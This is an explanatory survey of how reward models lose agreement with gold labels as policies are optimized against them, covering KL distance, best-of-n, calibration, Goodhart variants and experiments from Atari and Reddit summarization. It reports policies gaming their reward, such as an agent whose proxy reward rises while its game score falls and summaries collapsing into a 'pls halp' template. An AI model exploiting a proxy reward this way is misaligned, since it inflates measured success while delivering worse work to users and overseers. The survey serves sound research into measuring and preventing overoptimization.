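# How well reward models agree with gold labels as a policy is optimized against them

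## Reward models, gold labels and distance from the starting policy

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to an answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or a substitute for a person, has picked the better of two answers. They then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is the *policy*, and each saved state of it is a *checkpoint*. The reward model is called the *proxy reward model*, or proxy, because its score stands in for a judgment that people trust more but can't practically collect millions of times. That judgment is the *gold label*. It may be a person's choice, the output of a much larger reward model or an answer key. Gold labels also have errors, which matter late in training.

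Training a policy against a proxy reward model favors answers that score high, whether because they are good or because the proxy overrates them. So a proxy that matched the gold label on three out of four pairs before training may match it less often on the trained policy's answers. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to measure how large this decline is and how soon it begins.

The effect is older than chat assistants. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without giving them the game score. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared two clips of about 1.7 seconds each and chose by the true score, so the gold label was exact. The reward model was normally trained on new comparisons as the agent improved, up to 6,800 in a run. In one experiment, the team froze the reward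 model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch for 50 million steps. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did far worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The plot for these games shows the total reward from the frozen model climbing while the game score plummets. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprinted the plot in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as their example of an agent gaming its reward.

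These results are old. The networks were small, the plot has one run per game, and the tasks didn't involve language. Both lines in the plot are averages, so, like most later plots, it doesn't show the share of clip pairs that the frozen model and the game score still ranked the same way.

### From pairs to scores

Most reward models trained on preferences rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The network gives answer A a score r(A) and answer B a score r(B). The implied probability that a person prefers A is

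P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the formula turns the gap of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that the annotator picks A. The loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.20 for A and 1.70 for B. Training on a choice of A widens the gap a little, with a gradient of 0.18 (1 − 0.82), while a choice of B narrows it with a gradient of 0.82. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the implied probabilities fit the choices about as well as the network allows. To account for careless annotators, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that one label in ten was a coin toss, which kept every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

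The implied probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, which is why a single score doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Doubling both scores in the example widens the gap to 3.0 and raises the implied probability from 0.82 to 0.95, though A still ranks above B. Practitioners often rescale rewards because reinforcement learning is sensitive to their scale. Rescaling this way preserves the rankings but changes the implied probabilities, so any check of a proxy's implied probabilities has to use the scores that entered the loss.

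### Two ways to optimize against the scores

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the proxy scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above some baseline more likely and the others less likely. Several common algorithms take the baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. The next batch then comes from the updated policy, and the cycle may run thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so the quantity they maximize is

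average proxy score − λ × KL distance from the starting policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential shows what a scoring mistake can do. With λ = 0.5, an answer that receives 2 points too many ends up about 55 times likelier, relative to its rivals, than it should be.

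Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt from the starting policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the policy's weights. A larger n means stronger optimization, and n = 1 is the same as the starting policy.

Either method can lead to *overoptimization*, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stays flat or falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at raising the proxy score even on new prompts, so the problem is what that score measures.

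### KL distance

To compare an early checkpoint with a late one, or a best-of-16 sampler with a best-of-256 sampler, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. Most use the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current policy π from the starting policy π₀:

KL = average of log π(y) − log π₀(y), over answers y drawn from π

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the starting policy gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so Lambert treats "KL distance" as a colloquial term, though a convenient one. A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so practitioners sample answers from the current policy, add up the log-probabilities of their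 tokens under each policy, and average the difference.

For best-of-n there is a shortcut. Rank all the answers the starting policy might give from worst to best by proxy score, and let u be the position of an answer on that scale, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands near u with a density n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as high. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, the result is

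KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL by the formula, in nats | Highest possible proxy win rate over one draw from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The last column comes from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which showed that the best of n draws beats a fresh draw at most n times in n + 1. The best of n can win only if the top draw of all n + 1 is among the sampler's n, which has a probability of n/(n + 1).

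Beirami and colleagues also showed that the KL formula, which many papers had used as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Even with a very large n, the sampler can at most return the better answer every time, so its KL distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 4.55 nats at n = 256. The bound is tight when ties and repeated samples are rare. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long free-form answers will usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. A similar problem arises when a judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, since many of the n answers will tie for the top score and choosing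 among them moves the policy less than the formula implies. In all these cases, a plot based on the formula puts the best-of-n points too far to the right, so a decline that seems to begin at 4.5 nats actually began at a smaller KL distance.

Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further from its starting point in KL distance than best-of-n does. It also tends to gain less reward per nat, since best-of-n achieves close to the highest possible win rate for a given KL distance. Two policies at 4 nats, one from each method, may therefore have been optimized against the proxy to different degrees.

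### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

*Pairwise accuracy* measures agreement as the share of answer pairs that the proxy and the gold label rank the same way. If they agree on 150 pairs out of 200, accuracy is 75%. Random guessing would give 50% when there are no ties. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines accuracy over a stated distribution of pairs. Under this definition, a pair counts as an error if the proxy gives both answers the same score and the gold label does not. A proxy with a coarse scale can therefore lose accuracy without ever ranking the worse answer higher.

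Accuracy does not measure the proxy's confidence. *Calibration* is how closely the probability a reward model implies matches how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort predictions into bins, often ten, and compare the average predicted probability in each bin with the observed frequency. Plotting observed frequency against predicted probability gives a *reliability curve*, which is the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated model. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies this binning procedure to reward models on an RLHF benchmark.

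An example with 100 pairs of answers illustrates the numerical measures. On 60 pairs, the proxy gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, and the gold label agrees on 48 (80%). On the other 40, it gives a probability of 0.6, and the gold label agrees on 24 (60%, as predicted). Pairwise accuracy is therefore 72%. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted probability and the frequency of agreement in each bin, weighted by bin size: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the gold label agrees with the proxy and 0 if it doesn't. Here it is 0.198.

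Calibration error and the Brier score have different limitations, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes for reward models that grade steps of reasoning. If the proxy had assigned 0.8 wherever it assigned 0.9, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would still have been 0.192 because some pairs remain uncertain. A proxy that assigned 0.72 to every favourite, in clear cases and toss-ups alike, would also have a calibration error of zero, even though its probabilities wouldn't show which of its verdicts to trust. Only the Brier score, which would rise to 0.202, would reflect that loss.

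Calibration error is also misleading if it is computed only from the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer in each preference pair. Every outcome then counts as correct, so predictions of 0.6 appear to be right 100% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes this problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids it by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. Published calibration errors are comparable only if the pairs were recorded in the same way.

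Accuracy and calibration can improve together, but they don't always. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 26.7% for a baseline model on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, compared with 90.9% and 5.2% for its best model. These calibration errors are for three tiers of quality, not pair probabilities. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, adding noise to the training labels reduced calibration error, since contradictory labels penalize large gaps between scores and so discourage overconfidence. At a late checkpoint, the proxy may likewise still rank responses fairly well while its confidence is badly wrong, or the reverse, so neither accuracy nor calibration can be inferred from the other.

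### Which pairs

Studies report "the accuracy of the reward model" for three kinds of pair, and they often mix them.

*Fixed held-out pairs* come from a test set collected before training. *Static accuracy* is the proxy's pairwise accuracy on them. It can change during a run only if developers retrain the proxy, because a frozen proxy always gives the same pairs the same scores.

*On-policy accuracy* is measured on pairs of samples from the same checkpoint. These pairs change with every policy update, so the accuracy can change even if the proxy reward model is frozen.

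Most published win rates compare a checkpoint's answer with a baseline answer, which may come from the starting policy or a human writer. This comparison is evidence of whether the training so far has helped.

The training signal in reinforcement learning depends on how the proxy scores outputs from the same checkpoint relative to one another. Razin and colleagues point out that during training the proxy scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers may mislead. If the proxy overrated all of a checkpoint's answers by the same large amount, any comparison with the baseline would be unreliable, but the next update would be unaffected. Best-of-n also compares answers from a single policy, the starting one. As n grows, the result depends more on how the proxy orders the few answers it scores highest.

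When optimization has succeeded as measured by the proxy, the proxy scores the checkpoint's answer above the baseline's in nearly every pair. At n = 16, for example, it may score the selected answer above a fresh draw in 94% of pairs. The proxy then agrees with the gold label about as often as the gold label favours the selected answer. Pairwise accuracy and the gold win rate can differ by no more than the share of pairs in which the proxy ranks the baseline higher, here about 6 percentage points, so a gold win rate of 65% would put accuracy on these pairs between 59% and 71%. This makes it possible to estimate agreement from the many papers that report only win rates. The estimate does not show how well the proxy orders two answers from the same checkpoint.

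### Average score and agreement

Most published work plots an average, either the mean gold score or a gold win rate, against training steps or KL distance, and the best-known papers fit a curve to it. Readers must often infer agreement from this average, which is less reliable than it looks because the average and agreement can change differently.

In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the racing game Enduro better than the human demonstrator, even though its reward model agreed poorly with the labels. The reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest value the labels allowed, the worst fit of the nine games. Points in Enduro accrue continuously with speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the model failed to separate many such pairs. It did detect the events that matter, such as crashes.

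The opposite is also possible, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a proxy ranks one kind of worthless answer, such as those that repeat a rare phrase, above all ordinary answers. When it compares two ordinary answers or two worthless ones, it is right 95% of the time. The starting policy produces one worthless answer in a thousand, so on-policy accuracy is 94.8% and the flaw is easy to miss. Once training raises the share to one half, half of all pairs mix a worthless answer with an ordinary one. The proxy ranks all of these pairs wrongly, and accuracy drops to 47.5%. At a share of 99%, mixed pairs are rare again and accuracy is back at 93%, but the average gold score has fallen the whole way. Someone who measured on-policy accuracy only at the first and last checkpoints would wrongly conclude that the proxy had held up well.

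A gold curve can also be flat because the reward model barely separates the answers the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues proved that both the proxy score and the gold score then rise slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given gain grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance means at least a tenfold larger bound. The proxy score helps to distinguish the cases, because it hardly moves in such a stall but kept climbing in the three Atari games as the game score fell.

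## How much agreement falls when the reward model's errors are only random noise

Optimization can lower a proxy's agreement with the gold label even when the proxy's errors are only random noise, because it changes which answers the proxy compares. If agreement is 75% on pairs from before training and 65% on the trained policy's pairs, the proxy has not necessarily become worse at comparing answers. The measured accuracy should be compared with the accuracy that random noise alone would produce at the same amount of optimization.

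### Two normal scores

The simplest baseline assumes that, for any one prompt, the scores of the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve. Measure the proxy score and the gold score in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

gold = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise is normal and independent of the proxy score. For two answers drawn at random, the chance that both scores rank them the same way is

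pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 50% for r = 0 and 100% for r = 1. For r = 0.7, the arcsine is 0.775 and accuracy is 74.7%.

The same model can be written with the proxy as the gold score plus independent noise. A correlation of 0.7 then means that the noise varies slightly more than the gold score does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use this form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) to describe regressional Goodhart. This is the mildest version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but by less than their height suggests.

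In this model, an answer that scores one standard deviation higher on the proxy scores r standard deviations higher on the gold label, on average. This holds at every proxy score, so the expected gold score never falls as the proxy score rises, and random noise alone cannot explain a gold curve that turns downward.

### Winners bunch together

Best-of-16 sampling moves the policy about 1.8 nats. The winner's proxy score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the starting mean, and its gold score averages 0.7 × 1.77, or 1.24. If we compare the winners from two independent groups of 16 answers to the same prompt, the proxy and the gold label agree on which is better only about 65% of the time.

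The noise is as large as before, but the gaps between proxy scores are smaller. The standard deviation of the scores is 1 for single draws and 0.54 for winners, because winners all come from the thin upper end of the curve. The typical gap between two answers drops from 1.13 to 0.61, so the same amount of noise reverses more comparisons. Similarly, a college entrance exam predicts grades less well among admitted students than it would among all applicants.

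| n | KL by the formula, in nats | Average proxy score of the winner | Spread of winners' proxy scores | Average gold score of the winner | Accuracy between two winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 65% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 0.39 | 1.98 | 61% |

Accuracy drifts toward 50% as n grows, while the gold score keeps rising. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved a limiting version of this for a slightly different selection method, which keeps only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining answers goes to zero and the expected goal goes to infinity. They call this "benign" Goodhart. The correlation shrinks in inverse proportion to the threshold, even when the error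 is correlated with the goal. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, but a positive correlation between proxy and goal is enough.

Two teams could study the same proxy and the same winners and report opposite trends if they chose different pairs. If the best-of-16 winner is paired with a fresh draw from the starting policy instead of another winner, the gap between the two is usually wide, so accuracy rises from 75% to about 85%.

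Best-of-n selection lowers the proxy's accuracy because more pairs have close scores, but it doesn't affect calibration. Selection depends only on proxy scores, so a winner with a proxy score of 2 has the same expected gold score as any other answer with that proxy score. The chance that the proxy ranks a pair correctly then depends only on the gap between their proxy scores. With r = 0.7, it is 76% for a gap of 1 and 64% for a gap of 0.5, whether n is 1 or 256. If the proxy's implied probabilities matched these frequencies before selection, they would still match afterwards.

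The reliability curve helps separate bunching from a real fault. If accuracy falls from 75% to 65% but the curve hasn't changed, bunching accounts for the fall. If the proxy and the gold label now agree on only 60% of pairs with a gap of 1, the relation between them has changed. Accuracy clearly below 50% also points to a fault, since bunching can lower accuracy to 50% but no further.

### Ideal reinforcement learning keeps the spread

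Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a different effect in the same model. The exact solution's factor of exp(score/λ) moves a bell curve to the right without changing its width. The average proxy score rises by 1/λ at a cost of 1/(2λ²) nats, so

proxy gain = √(2 × KL)

At 1.84 nats, the gain is 1.92 standard deviations on the proxy and 1.34 on the gold label. The spread is still 1, so accuracy on pairs from the optimized policy is still 75%. At the same KL distance, best-of-16 has a gold gain only 8% smaller, but its accuracy is 9 percentage points lower. When accuracy falls as KL distance grows, the fall can therefore reflect the optimization method more than the quality of the proxy.

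The square-root formula is also an upper limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) showed that no algorithm can exceed a square-root limit if the upper tail of the rewards is no heavier than a normal distribution's. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the exact limit for any distribution of rewards, which reduces to the square-root formula when rewards are normally distributed. They also measured how close real methods come to the limit when a 1-billion-parameter model summarizes Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model gives safe answers. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, stayed on or near the limit. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it at every KL distance tested, as did DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs.

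Real checkpoints are therefore not the ideal policy of the formula, and nothing guarantees that their proxy scores keep their spread. An experimenter can check this from logged proxy scores without collecting any gold labels. If a checkpoint's scores on a typical prompt have s times the spread they had at the start, and still look roughly normal, the baseline accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(s × r/√(1 − r²))/π

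With r = 0.7 and s = 0.6, the expected agreement from random noise alone is 67%. A measured accuracy of 55% would therefore be evidence against the proxy, but 67% would not.

### Errors that break the baseline

The baseline assumes that errors are normally distributed, equally large for good and bad answers, and unrelated to anything the policy can change, but each of these assumptions can be wrong.

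A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. With normal errors, each further point of error is much less likely than the one before, so a very high proxy score probably belongs to a good answer that also had a lucky error. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if heavy-tailed errors are independent of the gold score and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, selecting for higher and higher proxy scores brings the expected gold score back to its starting average.

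A KL penalty gives no protection in that case. A policy can put a tiny probability c/t on answers that score above t, which adds about c to the average proxy score while the KL penalty shrinks to zero as t grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but penalizes boosting rare answers more heavily, rules out unlimited proxy gains for a broad class of tails.

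In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out the cases between these extremes for gold scores with a fixed maximum. With normal errors, best-of-n approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, the gold score plateaus. With Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it eventually returns to its average, though this may take a very large n. In simulations up to n = 512, the gold score turned down at all six correlations tested when the errors had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that under thick-tailed errors, even a proxy with an initial correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive when selection keeps less than the top 14%.

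Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked close to normally distributed. Since random samples rarely reach the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, but its results give some reason to think overoptimization has another cause. The researchers suspect errors that depend on the true quality of the answer.

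**Noisier scores for bad answers.** Normal errors can do harm if they are larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Averages decide the contest when n is small and spreads decide it when n is large. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

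n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a spread of 1. If wrong answers also have a spread of 1, the proxy ranks 76% of right–wrong pairs correctly and a larger n always helps. If wrong answers have a spread of 1.3, accuracy is 73% and the crossover comes near n = 260. With a spread of 1.5, accuracy is 71%, only five points lower than with equal spreads, but the crossover comes near n = 7. The approximation is crude for so small an n.

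Gui and colleagues proved a general form of this result, showing that as n grows, the gold score converges to the quality level with the noisiest proxy scores, which may be worse than a random answer. One of their simulated proxies ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet the gold score still declined under best-of-n. The problem can occur even when errors are unbiased, as in an example from Kwa and colleagues. Their proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers and makes large, unbiased errors only about those within one standard deviation of average. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling answers. They put the limit of the expected gold score at 0. Working through the example gives 1, but the gold score stops rising either way.

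A proxy may also reward features other than quality that the policy can change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a prompt whose possible answers are a good one (acceptability 0.9), a mediocre one (0.6) and a bad one (0.4). The starting policy gives the good and mediocre answers 49% of the time each and the bad one 2%. The proxy partly rewards a spurious feature that is strong in the bad answer, and it scores the good answer 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64.

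When two draws from the starting policy differ, the proxy ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because nearly all such pairs consist of the good and the mediocre answer. Best-of-4 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-256 returns the bad answer 99% of the time, and the average drops to 0.40. Accuracy among winners collapses much earlier. At n = 16 nearly every winner is either the good or the bad answer, and the proxy ranks the bad one higher, so accuracy is close to zero, which bunching could not produce.

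*Embedded Agency* distinguishes regressional Goodhart from *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. The change can be abrupt, which makes it harder to predict from earlier measurements. Gui and colleagues produced an abrupt change by changing only a reward model's input. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model to score 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. Given the question and the answer, it ranked 74% of pairs correctly, and the correctness of answers selected by best-of-n did not decline significantly up to n = 256. Given the answer alone, it ranked 58% of pairs correctly, and correctness peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. When they masked the question but kept the usual chat format, it ranked 70% of pairs correctly and correctness no longer declined significantly. The unfamiliar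 format may therefore have mattered as much as the missing question.

Gui and colleagues also examined how often such failures occur with 13 public reward models on five tasks with answer keys. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by proxy score was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. With three of those six reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, best-of-32 was 8 to 17 percentage points less likely than a random pick to return a correct program.

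### Equal accuracy, unequal losses

If the normal baseline described real reward models, a developer would need to know only their accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a shared pool of about 112,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each model served as the gold label in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimized a policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by best-of-1280 sampling (a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats by the best-of-n formula) and by PPO with no KL penalty.

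The measure of success is the gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself with the same settings. A value of 1 means that the two gains are equal. For best-of-n under the normal baseline, this ratio equals r, the correlation between proxy and gold scores, for every n, so a proxy with 75% accuracy should achieve 0.71.

Wen and colleagues also derived what accuracy would imply about overoptimization if the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise. They define the degree of overoptimization as the expected gold score divided by the expected proxy score, both in raw units, so a *lower* value means that more of the proxy's gain is illusory. In the normal model this ratio is r². They expressed accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but the arcsine formula gives the relation directly:

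gold score / proxy score = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

The ratio is 0.10 at 60% accuracy, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%.

The reward models followed this curve only loosely. The correlations between static accuracy on RewardBench and the success measure were:

| Correlation | Best-of-1280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (values) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (ranks) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall (pairwise order) | 0.66 | 0.47 |

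The Kendall figures mean that, of two proxies, the more accurate one led to the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Accuracy is clearly useful for choosing a reward model, but proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different losses.

Exchanging the proxy and the gold model leaves accuracy unchanged, because each ranks the same share of pairs the way the other does. In the normal baseline, the exchange also leaves the success measure unchanged. In the experiment, the success measure showed no obvious symmetry, and PPO produced more extreme values than best-of-n. The shape of the gold curves also depended on the choice of gold model. The gold score hardly declined as best-of-n became stronger when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but with 15% of that model's labels flipped, the score declined noticeably under nearly every proxy,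 which independent normal noise cannot cause.

The exact correlations are somewhat uncertain because the 90 combinations reuse ten closely related models. In another set of PPO runs with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation without a KL penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61. With a penalty of 0.05 it rose to 0.67, but small differences are hard to interpret when two nominally identical settings differ by 0.13.

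Expected calibration error barely predicted losses, with Spearman correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, compared with about 0.64 for accuracy. The weak correlation is unsurprising for best-of-n, since rescaling a proxy's scores changes its calibration but not which responses it selects. Tracking one proxy's reliability curve through training could still be useful, because the scale of its scores stays fixed.

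Measuring accuracy on answers that the Llama policy itself gave before optimization did not clearly help either. The correlation was lower than with the original RewardBench answers for best-of-n (0.64 against 0.75) and slightly higher for PPO (0.65 against 0.61). The quality of the answers in the test pairs mattered more. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted results for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling answer best predicted results for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's more aggressive optimization.

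Accuracy also gives every misranked pair the same weight, although some mistakes do no harm to training and a few help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by its expected harm to reinforcement learning. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

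## Human labels on optimized summaries and chat answers, 2020 to 2022

Random noise can lower a proxy's accuracy on optimized answers, but it can't make the gold score fall. The gold score did fall in an OpenAI experiment that used human choices as gold labels. The experiment, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The main models were built like GPT-3 but had only 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, so the numbers come from systems far weaker than current ones.

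### Summaries compared with human-written ones

The starting policy had learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Labelers chose the better of two summaries of a post, and the team trained a proxy reward model on those choices. They then trained policies against the proxy with PPO and a KL penalty.

They reached different KL distances by varying the strength of the penalty. For one version of the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, a penalty of 0.10 gave a policy at 3.8 nats, 0.07 gave one at 9.4 nats and 0.05 gave one at 19.0 nats. Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL distance by five, slightly more than the factor of four that the ideal solution gives for normally distributed scores. They also optimized one policy until it reached 250 nats.

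Labelers compared summaries from these policies with the ones the Reddit users wrote. A policy's actual preference rate is the share of these comparisons it won. Its predicted rate comes from the proxy's scores. The team had shifted the scores to average zero for human-written summaries, so a score of 2 implies about an 88% chance of beating a typical human-written summary.

Labelers liked the summaries more under light optimization. Under stronger optimization, they preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Stiennon and colleagues plotted the actual and predicted preference rates against KL distance but gave no figures for the peak in the actual rate or for the point where the correlation turned negative. Past the peak, policies with higher reward model scores win fewer comparisons, but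 the correlation across the whole series of policies turns negative only later, once the losses past the peak outweigh the gains before it.

The peak applies only to that one proxy. After collecting more labels, the team trained new proxies and new policies. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy, at 18.0 nats, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate them. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy, at 14.0 nats, beat them about 70% of the time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the gains in quality with open models, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released.

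The earlier proxy failed partly because, at 250 nats, it was scoring summaries unlike any its labelers had compared. It was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and only about 2,600 of them included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy was 1.8 nats from its starting point. The most strongly selected summaries in the data came from best-of-63 sampling, at 3.2 nats.

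The summaries from the 250-nat policy are long and odd. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The printed examples share a template: somebody stubbornly does something, followed by three question marks, a list of areas of life that this is "negatively effecting", and a plea such as "pls halp". They still give the rough gist of each post. Since nearly every summary follows the template, the proxy could badly overrate this policy relative to human writers and still rank two of its summaries by how well they fit the post.

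Simple tests on fixed pairs found related faults in the later proxies. When people improved a summary by lengthening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter proxy scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, as often as human evaluators chose it. When they improved a summary by shortening it, the proxy scored the edited version higher 66% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowers their preference rate by about 5 percentage points.

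In another test, the team appended "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter proxy scored the version with the question higher in 66% of pairs, compared with 25% for the larger proxy. The pleas for help in the overoptimized summaries may come from the same error, although those summaries were optimized against an earlier version of the small proxy. An error this specific is easy to miss in accuracy averaged over an ordinary held-out set.

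The team also tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048, or 6.6 nats by the formula. They compared three of their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked earlier and much lower when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used any of the reward models. At equal average proxy scores, labelers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, even though the PPO policies had moved further in KL distance from the starting policy. On this task, proxy score was therefore more useful than KL distance for comparing policies across the two methods.

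### Accuracy on pairs from one policy

In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues also measured on-policy accuracy. They sampled pairs of summaries from the same policy at the same randomness setting and checked how often different scorers agreed with a labeler.

| Scorer compared with a labeler | Pairs from 1.3B imitation policy | Pairs from 6.7B imitation policy | Pairs from 6.7B policy after PPO |
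|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE | 57.7% ± 1.3 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |
| Longer summary wins | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |
| Another labeler | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

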